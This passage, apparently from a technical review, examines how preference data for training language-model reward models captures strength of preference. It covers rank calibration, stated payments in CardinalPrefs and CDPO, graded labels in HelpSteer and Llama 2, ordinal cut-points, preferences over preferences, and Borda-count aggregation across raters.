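The new spacing is a convention. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile of reference answers raises the reward as much as moving from the 90th to the 100th, even if raters would barely notice one of these steps and care a great deal about the other. Balashankar and colleagues then reshape the spacing to suit how developers will use the model. Under best-of-N, an answer that beats a share u of the model's answers becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. With N = 4, an answer at the top becomes four times as likely, and a median answer half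 as likely. Best-of-N seldom selects mediocre answers, so improving them helps little. For best-of-4, the team used a reward of e^(10u), which puts almost all of the incentive near the top. For cases where an attacker will make many attempts and keep the most harmful answer, they used a function that concentrates the incentive near the bottom.

They compared the resulting models with the best existing methods by win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer beats the reference model's. With best-of-4 selection, the gain was up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarising Reddit posts, and against repeated attacks it was up to 5%. Calibration without reshaping also improved the ordinary win rate on the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, and matched the best methods on summaries. A larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences on about 77% of pairs, judged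 the answers.

Win rate is itself ordinal, since it counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. These results show that ranks are a good training signal when the aim is to win more comparisons. They don't show whether the gaps between the original scores held information about how much users would gain. The calibrated score also depends on the reference model. A score of 0.75 means that an answer is better than three quarters of what that model produces for the prompt, so if the model handles the prompt badly, an answer can score 0.75 and still be wrong.

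## Asking raters how much an improvement is worth

A win rate gives a model the same credit for polishing a sentence as for removing a dangerous mistake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can correct this if raters record only which answer is better. They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the improvement.

Their example compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B has slightly better style on the other two prompts, so B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is ahead by 99.6, and B would need more than 500 such wins to overtake it.

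A developer faces this choice only if no available model has both the safe medical answer and the better style. If training could set each answer independently, an ordering would be enough, because the developer could choose the best answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum instead assume that the feasible models are limited to those close to the pretrained model and within what the network's weights can represent. To look for trade-offs in practice, they followed a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The average loss on 100 validation comparisons fell, but on 27% of them it ended higher than it began, meaning the model had shifted towards the answer the rater rejected. Some of these shifts may come from noisy labels rather than a real conflict between prompts.

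### Why comparisons cannot settle the trade-off

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can pick the best feasible model for every possible set of preferences. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better poem. A developer who values the improvement in the medical answer at 10 and the improvement in the poem at 1 prefers model 1, while a developer who values them at 1 and 10 prefers model 2.

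If each developer labels the data, the two datasets are identical, because the developers agree on which medical answer and which poem is better. An algorithm given the same data returns the same model, which is wrong for one of the developers. More comparisons don't help, since the developers would agree on those too. The result applies to reward models, DPO, and later methods that take preference strength from a reward model trained on comparisons.

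The theorem doesn't establish how often an algorithm will choose the wrong model. If most improvements matter about equally, counting wins will usually find the right one. The theorem also assumes each choice is free of error, which rules out the information about strength that a Bradley-Terry model gets from split votes.

The two developers in the proof also agree about every gamble between answers to a single prompt, so von Neumann-Morgenstern lottery questions would not tell them apart if each question stayed within one prompt. The data lack an exchange rate between prompts. Asking which whole model a developer prefers would supply one, but Whitfill and Slocum note that a labeller might need weeks to choose between GPT-4o and Grok 3. Another option is to ask which of two improvements is larger. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that such rankings can, under reasonable assumptions, determine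 utilities up to a linear transformation. The rankings would have to compare improvements on different prompts to give an exchange rate.

### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum measure improvements in money. Their labellers rank the better answer first and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Unlike grades, dollar amounts have meaningful ratios, so an improvement valued at $5 is worth five times as much as one valued at $1. For part of the data, the labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement set at 1.

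Write w for the stated payment to move from answer y to the better answer y′. The reward model minimises the average of

loss = (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

If w is 5 and the model predicts a gap of 2, the loss is 9. The loss falls to 0 at a gap of 5 and rises beyond that. Fitting the model to a single payment therefore gives a finite gap, while fitting it to a single vote under Bradley-Terry does not. If two labellers offer 4 and 6 for the same improvement, the best-fitting gap is 5.

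CDPO, the cardinal version of DPO, applies the same squared error directly to the language model. It replaces the reward gap with β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the better answer over the worse one. For a payment w, the loss is zero when those odds have risen by a factor of e^(w/β). With β = 0.1, a payment of 0.2 corresponds to a factor of about 7, and a payment of 0.4 to a factor of about 55. Ordinary DPO has no such target and weights every comparison equally.

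Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the learned reward selects the best feasible model if the payments are accurate for every pair of answers to every prompt. Those payments must reflect everything that makes a prompt important, including how often users ask it. An improvement worth $0.20 on a question asked a thousand times is worth more in total than a $100 improvement on a question asked once. Labellers price one answer at a time, so the frequencies have to come from the mix of prompts in the training data.

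Earlier researchers mostly avoided asking raters how strong their preferences were. Kaufmann and colleagues cite two reasons, the extra effort and the difficulty people have in judging their own preferences. The extra effort seems minor here, since labellers told Whitfill and Slocum that naming a payment added roughly 6–10% to the time each comparison took.

### What the payments added in training

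The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgments. The prompts and answers come from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The five labellers were undergraduates and experienced freelancers, who earned about $15 an hour. In one comparison with a high value (6.34), the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another with a low value (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal.

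As a check on label quality, Whitfill and Slocum tested how well models trained with CDPO and DPO predicted payments not used in training. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.92% lower. CDPO could have a lower error even if the payments were only noise, although the researchers argue that the errors would then have been similar. Suppose payments are $1 or $3 at random. A model that always predicts $2 has a mean squared error of 1, while a model that predicts $1 or $3 at random has an error of 2. The first model has half the error, even though its predictions contain no information about which improvements matter more. CDPO learns to make safe predictions like these because it trains on squared error, and DPO does not. A correlation between predicted and actual payments would be better evidence.

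A more direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. They first chose the better answer on each prompt and put a price on the difference. DPO and CDPO then each weighted the two models in a mixture, and a method was counted as correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred. If each model has one fixed answer per prompt, DPO gives more weight to the model with more wins, and CDPO to the one with the larger total payment. The experiment therefore tests whether adding up payments predicts an overall preference better than counting wins.

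CDPO was correct more often than DPO, in 90.27% of 401 trials compared with 83.29%. In the 48 trials where they disagreed, CDPO was correct in 91.67% and DPO in 33.33%. These add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the labeller was indifferent. The percentages imply that the labeller was indifferent in 12 of these trials, and that CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36 and DPO in 4. In 35 of the trials where the methods agreed, both chose the model the labeller did not prefer.

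This is the paper's best evidence that stated payments contain information that choices lack. It may overstate the benefit, because labellers named the prices before giving their overall verdict, and some may have just added the prices up. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

To test how much strength information helps when it has no errors, they replaced human judgments with a reward model's scores. DPO received only which of two answers scored higher, while CDPO received the difference in scores. They trained Mistral-7B with each method and used the reward model to score its answers to 1,000 new prompts. CDPO raised the average reward over the starting model's by 50% more than DPO did. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with a big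 difference in reward. But they used the same reward model to label the training data and score the results, so this is close to a best case for CDPO.

The last experiment used the human payments in CardinalPrefs to train the same model. For the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style. The Arena-Hard benchmark compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

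| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labellers' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, CDPO gets about as many comparisons right as DPO but more of the ones that matter, and it is somewhat less accurate on style. However, most of the agreement figures are near the 50% expected from guessing, and they change a lot with β, the strength of the pull towards the reference model. When β was 0.01, payment-weighted agreement was 47.2% for DPO and 75.6% for CDPO, and when β was 0.25, it was 22.8% and 28.2%. CDPO matched or beat DPO at every setting, but Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results.

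On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more comparisons than DPO, but both models won fewer than 6 in 100. A model with more than seven billion parameters might benefit less, because it could learn the medical correction and the better style together, with fewer trade-offs.

### Payments that nobody makes

The labellers only stated what they would pay. Economists call the gap between stated and actual payments hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum consider it minor and cite a paper by Murphy, Allen and colleagues. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* covers 28 studies and reports a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35, but a few very large values raised the mean to 2.60.

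Other reviews disagree about the size of the bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, reports overstatement by a factor of two, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports a factor of 3.2. However, Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025), in *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ*, tested more than 2,100 investors in Germany and France and found that willingness to pay was not significantly higher when the choices were hypothetical.

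The average overstatement matters less here than whether labellers overstate every amount by the same factor. If they always stated double what they would actually pay, every trade-off would stay the same. But the main finding of Murphy and colleagues is that people overstate larger amounts by a larger factor. Their model predicts a ratio of stated to actual payment of about 1 for a stated $10, 1.5 for $21.50 and 2 for $32.50.

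Suppose one model makes a single improvement that a labeller prices at $32.50, and another makes three improvements priced at $10 each. The first model ranks higher on stated totals, with $32.50 against $30. If the labeller's overstatement followed this pattern, the actual totals would be $16.25 and $30, and the second model would be better. Multiplying all payments by a constant cannot correct the ranking. But the pattern comes from average payments for different goods in different studies, and may not hold within one person's answers.

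For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the type of product mattered more clearly than its price. They estimate that direct questions overstate what people would pay by about 9% for convenience goods and 28% for specialty goods, which take unusual effort to find and compare. If sound medical advice resembles a specialty good and a tidier paragraph a convenience good, a stated ratio of 10 to 1 would correspond to a true ratio of about 8.5 to 1. An error of that size wouldn't change the verdict in the original example, where the ratio is 500 to 1, but it could matter in closer cases.

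The two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about how to ask. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking people for a price was more accurate than inferring one from their choices among products, which supports the labelling format in CardinalPrefs. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people made choices.

Even a precise figure for average overstatement would leave the main question open. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* argues that such averages don't reveal how hypothetical stakes bias the differences between experimental conditions. Training on payments depends on differences too, between one improvement and another. Each CardinalPrefs labeller priced thousands of improvements, so the figures they had just typed could also have influenced the next ones. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions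 are hypothetical* reports that starting figures affect people's valuations only when no purchase follows.

### Are the payments on one scale?

Real payments would still measure value correctly only if every dollar were worth the same to the labeller, which Whitfill and Slocum assume throughout. Suppose a labeller has $100 to spend and logarithmic utility for money, so that each further dollar spent lowers their utility by more than the last. Paying $50 then lowers it 6.6 times as much as paying $10, so an improvement priced at five times another is really worth 6.6 times as much. With $10,000 to spend, the figure is 5.01. The assumption is therefore reasonable for small improvements, but it understates the value of the largest ones, partly because labellers can't offer more than they have, even to avoid a fatal medical error.

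Labellers may also use different scales, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's payments by that person's standard deviation. If one labeller offers $10, $20 and $30 and another offers $1, $2 and $3, both sets become 1, 2 and 3. This adjustment is right if they priced similar improvements and the second labeller just uses smaller numbers. But if the first labeller had medical questions and the second had minor edits, the adjustment removes a real tenfold difference in importance. Each comparison in the training data has only one labeller, so we can't tell from the payments which explanation is correct. On a small separate set that several people labelled, agreement was about 67%.

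Dividing different labellers' payments by different constants changes the trade-offs between the prompts they labelled. The researchers justify the division by saying that multiplying rewards by a constant changes nothing, but that is true only when the same constant is applied to all the rewards.

Some payments may not reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot. People sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate the two separately. CardinalPrefs avoids such open contradictions because labellers rank the answers before pricing the difference, but the price may still depend on what they happen to notice.

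When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They recommend showing annotators the same item again in a later session, or with equivalent wording, to check whether their answers are stable.

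Payments, like Bradley-Terry gaps, should add up. A labeller who would pay $5 to move from answer C to answer A, and $1 to move from B to A, should pay $4 to move from C to B. If the labeller offers $2 instead, either their preferences are unstable or the payments don't measure value on a linear scale.

### One unit, but a separate zero for each prompt

Suppose all these problems were solved and every payment were exact. A uniqueness theorem in the appendix to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* states what would remain unknown. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences over models exactly when

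r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some function b of the prompt. The unit a must be the same for all prompts, which is the exchange rate that comparisons lacked. The constant b(x) can still differ from prompt to prompt, as under Bradley-Terry, because payments depend only on differences and every model has to give some answer to every prompt.

In the original example, the labeller would pay $100 for the better medical answer. The rewards could be 0 for the dangerous answer and 100 for a good one. They could also be −150 for an answer that recommends a lethal dose and −50 for one that recommends a dose that will only make the patient ill. A labeller might well pay $100 to avoid the lethal dose and still reject both answers. Both pairs of rewards differ by 100, so CDPO has the same target in each case and pushes the model equally hard towards the better answer.

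As with lotteries, the missing zero point could be set by a question about rejection, meaning no answer at all. Suppose the labeller would pay $5 to replace the worse answer with the better one, and $3 to get the better answer instead of none. If no answer is worth $0, the better answer is worth $3 and the worse one −$2, so the labeller would pay $2 to avoid the worse answer. If the payments between answers were accurate, one such question per prompt would place all its answers above or below rejection. CardinalPrefs includes only payments for replacing one answer with another.

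## Labels such as slightly better and much better

Few preference datasets contain prices, and developers who record preference strength usually ask raters for a grade in words. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 40,000 comparisons in which raters called one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other. The dataset codes these grades as 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign if the first answer won. Raters could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

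The grades rank differences by size, but their numeric codes don't establish that "much better" is three times as large a difference as "slightly better". Developers can discard the grades, choose the spacing between them, or try to learn it from the data.

### How "much better" enters the loss

Suppose a rater calls one answer much better than another, and the reward model currently scores it 2 points higher. A developer who ignores how much better the rater said it was can use the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(s), where s is the score gap. The loss here is 0.13, and it would be the same if the rater had said "slightly better".

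A margin loss subtracts a number m that depends on the grade:

loss = −log σ(s − m).

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language model of that name, proposed this loss. One of its schemes sets m to 3 for the top grade, and to 2, 1 and 0 for the grades below. With m = 3, the loss on this pair rises to 1.31, and the pull towards a wider gap, 1 − σ(s − m), rises from 0.12 to 0.73. The pull is still 0.5 at a gap of exactly 3 and stays positive however wide the gap becomes, so the margin isn't a target.

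Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the spacing instead, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. In their model, the rater perceives the gap s plus some logistic noise, and cut-points c₁ < c₂ < c₃ divide the possible results into grades. Then

P(slightly better) = σ(c₂ − s) − σ(c₁ − s),

P(better) = σ(c₃ − s) − σ(c₂ − s),

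P(much better) = σ(s − c₃).

Their most effective version uses the same cut-points with a minus sign when the other answer wins, and counts a perceived gap between −c₁ and c₁ as a tie. The loss is −log of the probability of the grade the rater gave, and training adjusts the rewards and the cut-points together. For "much better", this is a margin loss with c₃ as a learned margin. The middle grades have a boundary on each side, so a gap can also be too wide for them.

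The table shows the pull on our pair, with its gap of 2, for two possible grades. A minus sign means training narrows the gap. The last row uses illustrative cut-points of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The table also includes two other hand-set schemes that Afsharrad and colleagues describe. In one, developers multiply the loss by a weight. In the other, they read the grade as a probability that the chosen answer is better.

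| Use of the grade | Pull if "much better" | Pull if "slightly better" | Best gap for "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 0.12 | 0.12 | No finite gap |
| Margin of 3 or 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | No finite gap |
| Weight of 3 or 1 | 0.36 | 0.12 | No finite gap |
| Probability of 95% or 75% | 0.07 | −0.13 | 1.1 |
| Learned cut-points | 0.62 | −0.44 | 1.0 |

Under the first three schemes, training doesn't correct a model that scores a "slightly better" pair 10 points apart. Margins and weights strengthen the training signal for some pairs, but they don't specify how large any score gap should be.

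Treating grades as probabilities determines the size of the score gap, but the choice of probability is a guess. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives 60% as an example for "slightly better", which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.4, while the 75% in the table corresponds to 1.1. The paper's method assumes a "wisdom of the crowd", meaning that raters' figures are right on average even if each is off. The paper also makes a good case for offering more grades. A rater who sees a tie but must pick a winner records a preference they don't have, which adds noise. In the paper's experiments, finer grades improved reward models, as did including a certain proportion of ties.

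### Small gains from fixed margins

Meta's raters for Llama 2 wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and graded the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The researchers collected over 1.4 million comparisons and tested two sets of margins on the reward model for helpfulness. The table shows how often the model agreed with the raters on held-out pairs.

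| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain is half a percentage point at most. Both sets of margins space the grades equally and differ only in overall size, so the experiment can't show whether equal spacing fits the raters' judgments. The margins also pushed scores towards two extremes, more so when the margins were large. The researchers saw this as a reason to work on calibration, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

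A year later, Meta dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished as the data grew. This makes sense if a network trained on many plain choices can already infer much of the strength of preference by generalising between similar pairs, though Meta reported no test of that explanation.

More recent results for fixed margins are also modest. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) compares models trained by DPO with and without fixed margins on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, using a reward model as judge. A one-billion-parameter model trained with margins won 50.6% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and an eight-billion-parameter model won 54.8%.

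### What learned cut-points recover

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with the three hand-set schemes on two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. Their best version had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations, each run with one random seed. The method is therefore competitive but not consistently better.

Accuracy at predicting the grade is a more direct test of spacing. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset with seven possible grades from −3 to 3, the model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. But about 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs average to a tie and another 33% to a slight preference, so always predicting a tie would be exact for roughly 22% and within one grade for roughly 55%. The model has learned something about the strength of preferences, though not much about exact grades. It did better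 on HelpSteer3, with about 55% exact and 85% within one grade.

The unit of the learned scale is still partly a choice. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair falls between its correct cut-points, multiplying all the rewards and cut-points by any number above 1 lowers the loss. Training would therefore keep enlarging the scale indefinitely, so they add a penalty on large cut-points. The strength of this penalty affects how many points separate "slightly better" from "much better".

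The penalty holds down all of their model's gaps, including those on pairs it ranks correctly, and this undermines one of their headline results. When their model ranked a benchmark pair wrongly, the average gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for a plain Bradley-Terry model, and they describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But the two models' gaps are on different scales, so each average must be divided by its own model's typical gap before they can be compared. The number of errors can be compared directly, and it fell from 433 to 282.

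Learned cut-points also assume that all raters draw the lines between grades in the same places. In HelpSteer3, raters from one vendor most often chose "better", while grades from the vendor that handled the multilingual data clustered around a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If the two vendors' raters use the grades differently, a single set of cut-points will count part of that difference as a difference between the answers.

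### Grades and ratings of the same answers

Instead of asking raters to grade the difference between two answers, developers could calculate it from raters' scores for each answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using raters who did both. The raters saw a prompt with two answers, rated the helpfulness of each on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, and then graded their preference. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these data and measured their pairwise accuracy on RewardBench.

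| Training data and method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings, predicted directly | 93.0 |
| Preferences, grade discarded | 91.5 |
| Preferences, grade as margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, grade as weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with grade as weight | 93.7 |

Ratings and preferences do about equally well if the training makes good use of the preference grade, and combining them does slightly better than either alone. But RewardBench tests only order, so it misses the main advantage of ratings, which is that a model trained on them gives scores that mostly stay between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that model for filtering data with an absolute cut-off. Their best preference-trained model scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7, and they say these scores can be interpreted only by comparison with those of other answers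 to the same prompt. They call the rating-trained scores well calibrated, but staying within the range is weak evidence for that, since a model could do so and still predict 3 for answers that deserve a 1.

Ratings are also coarser than preference grades. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness rating. Overall, though, the preference grades and the differences between ratings had a correlation of 0.90.

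An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found far more conflict. One group of people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The ratings implied a different verdict from the direct choice in 59% of 500 comparisons. Most of these conflicts were mild. In 45% of all comparisons, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% the two formats gave opposite winners.

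Some of that conflict is ordinary disagreement, since different people did the two tasks. Even when four people all made direct choices, the fourth agreed with the verdict of the other three only about 63% of the time, counting cases where just one side said "equal" as half an agreement. Still, verdicts from the two formats were only weakly related. They agreed on 41% of comparisons, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each format produced ties and wins. GPT-3.5 did both tasks itself, and its verdicts still conflicted in 58% of comparisons.

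The newer correlation of 0.90 does not refute these results, because the HelpSteer2 raters saw both answers when they rated them, and the researchers removed outlying preference grades and the pairs with the most disagreement. People can evidently keep ratings and preferences consistent when they give both in one sitting, but ratings of answers seen alone may still produce a different order.

The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues used best-of-64 to select answers with two reward models, one trained on ratings and the other on choices. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated each answer on its own, the gains were 4.3 points with the reward model trained on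 choices and 5.0 with the one trained on ratings.

### Strength, confidence or an obvious flaw

A rater may say "much better" because the difference matters a lot, because they are sure of their choice, or because one answer has an obvious flaw. These reasons often occur together, but in the essay with one misspelled word, the flaw is obvious and trivial. The lowest grade in Llama 2, "negligibly better / unsure", combines the first two reasons by covering both a small difference and a rater who can't tell which answer is better.

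Greater agreement between raters at stronger grades would fit all three readings. Khorasani and colleagues measured this agreement in an audit of HelpSteer3. They set aside one rater's grade at a time, kept the cases where the remaining raters all preferred the same answer, and checked whether the held-out rater preferred it too. The held-out rater agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 cases when the remaining raters' grades averaged 1.5 or less, and in all 2,065 cases when they averaged 2.5 or more. The difference is only 3.65 percentage points, and Khorasani and colleagues say it does not establish equal spacing between the grades.

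The perfect agreement follows from how Nvidia filtered the data. For each pair, the researchers kept the three grades closest to each other, and they removed the pair if those three spanned more than 2. They would keep a pair graded 1, 1 and −1, which spans 2, but remove one graded 2, 2 and −1, which spans 3. A dissenting rater can therefore appear only when both of the others said "slightly better". The audit's totals match this pattern exactly. The 2,349 unanimous pairs supply three cases each and the 118 pairs with one dissenter supply one each, for a total of 7,165. The audit can't show how often people reject a judgment of "much better", because the filter had already removed those cases.

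Unfiltered grades are much less reliable. In HelpSteer2, agreement between raters on direction and strength was 0.49 before a similar filter and 0.84 after it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Khorasani and colleagues also express the difference between strength and confidence in a formula. Let q be the amount of noise in judgments on a given prompt. If a grade measures strength, it means that the reward gap exceeds some threshold t. If it measures confidence, it means that the gap exceeds t × q, so a noisy prompt requires a larger gap. They trained models on each assumption and compared them with ordinary DPO. The strength version had a higher win rate than the confidence version with the larger model (55.8% versus 53.3%) but a lower one with the smaller model (55.9% versus 56.9%), so the experiment doesn't settle the question. Most of the training prompts can't distinguish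 the two assumptions, because 22,112 of the 22,756 have only one pair of answers, and a single pair can't separate a large gap from low noise.

The best evidence that these labels reflect strength of preference comes from HelpSteer2, where 93.4% of strong preferences came with a difference of 3 or 4 points in helpfulness. A trivial but obvious slip should not lower helpfulness by that much, so raters probably seldom chose the strongest label because of one. But the raters gave both judgments together and may have made them match. Neither judgment can reflect a serious error that the rater missed. It seems reasonable to treat the labels as ordered categories of perceived difference, with the weaker ones also reflecting uncertainty.

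### Preferences over preferences

Raters can also order differences without using grades at all. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing two preferences, A over B and C over D, and asking which is stronger. If the answer is the first, then

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D).

The two pairs can belong to different prompts, so these judgments can provide some of the information about trade-offs between prompts that ordinary comparisons lack. Raters also don't need a private standard for "much better". The idea comes from MACBETH, a decision analysis method that builds a numerical value scale from verbal judgments about differences in attractiveness.

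An ordering of differences is not yet an interval scale. Suppose the worst of three answers has value 0 and the best has value 1. If a rater says that the step from middle to best is larger than the step from worst to middle, the middle answer could be anywhere below 0.5. Measurement theory gives conditions under which the ordering fixes the values completely, apart from the unit and the zero:

- The rater can order all the differences without cycles, and reversing two differences reverses their order.
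- Differences add up consistently. If A to B is at least as large as D to E, and B to C at least as large as E to F, then A to C is at least as large as D to F.
- The supply of answers is rich enough that, for any two unequal differences, some answer marks off a part of the larger one that exactly equals the smaller one.
- No difference is infinitely larger than another, so a finite number of equal steps can span any of them.

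Raters could violate the first two conditions, and researchers can test for that. A finite dataset cannot meet the richness condition in general, but it can come close. If nine other answers divided the range from worst to best into ten equal steps, comparing differences would place the middle answer within a tenth of the range. If raters only judge differences between answers to the same prompt, each prompt still has its own arbitrary constant, as it does with payments.

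Chittepu and colleagues train a model on these judgments with the margin loss, using the model's current gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. If the stronger preference has a gap of 2 and the weaker one a gap of 1, the loss is −log σ(2 − 1) = 0.31. The training step treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

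They tested the method with DPO, without human judgments about strength. In the main experiments, the labels came from differences between scores that language models had given to the answers. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the trained model was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the nearest baseline at picking the better answer. Its gaps followed the order of the score differences well, but their linear correlation with those differences was much weaker, so the model had learned the order better than the spacing. Pairing preferences at random gave lower accuracy but the strongest correlations, and the model wrote better answers. When a language model judged directly which preference was stronger, the method improved the written answers but not the accuracy.

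## Pooling raters whose preferences differ in strength

Developers usually merge the comparisons of many raters into one dataset and train a single reward model on it, without identifying which rater made each choice. Each answer then gets one score, even if some raters care about it a lot and others hardly at all.

Suppose 70 people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility and 30 prefer B by 5, and assume for now that a unit means the same for everyone. Choosing B gives the 30 who prefer it a total of 150 units, more than the 70 units the others would gain from A. The table shows A's share of the votes in this group and in one split 60 to 40.

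| How people choose | 70 prefer A, 30 prefer B | 60 prefer A, 40 prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 70% | 60% |
| By the Bradley-Terry rule | 51% | 44% |
| By the same rule, with ten times the noise | 48% | 47% |
| Higher total utility | B, by 150 to 70 | B, by 200 to 60 |

Without noise, a vote shows only which option a rater prefers, so A wins in both groups. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, which turns a utility gap into a choice probability through the logistic function, people with a weak preference often vote against it. Each of the seventy picks A only 73% of the time, while each of the thirty picks B more than 99% of the time. With this noise, the vote totals partly reflect how strong the preferences are, enough to put B ahead in the 60–40 group but not in the 70–30 group.

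The signal saturates because nobody can vote for B more than 100% of the time. A preference of 1 unit moves a person's vote 23 percentage points away from an even split, and a preference of 5 units moves it 49 points, so a preference five times as strong counts only about twice as much. If the thirty preferred B by 50 units instead of 5, A would still win with 51%.

With ten times the noise, all the preferences fall in the range where the logistic curve is almost straight. The stronger preference then counts 4.9 times as much as the weaker one, and B wins in both groups. But the margins are so narrow that telling 48% from an even split would take a few thousand votes.

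### Scores that rank answers by Borda count

With more than two answers, the fitted scores also depend on which other answers each one faced. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward learning on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. The Borda count of an answer a is the average share of votes it wins:

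BC(a) = (1/m) · Σ_b p(a, b),

where m is the number of answers, p(a, b) is the share of people who choose a over b, and an answer gets one half against itself. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted share, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

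Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a condition under which this order matches average utility. Each person's utility for an answer can be written as the average utility plus a personal deviation. The two orders agree if the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution has some probability close to zero. They can differ when one answer matters far more than the others to some people. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but much worse for the students who need the money.

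The orders can differ even if the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. The paper's proof of this uses three answers, here called X, Y and Z, and people who choose without noise.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

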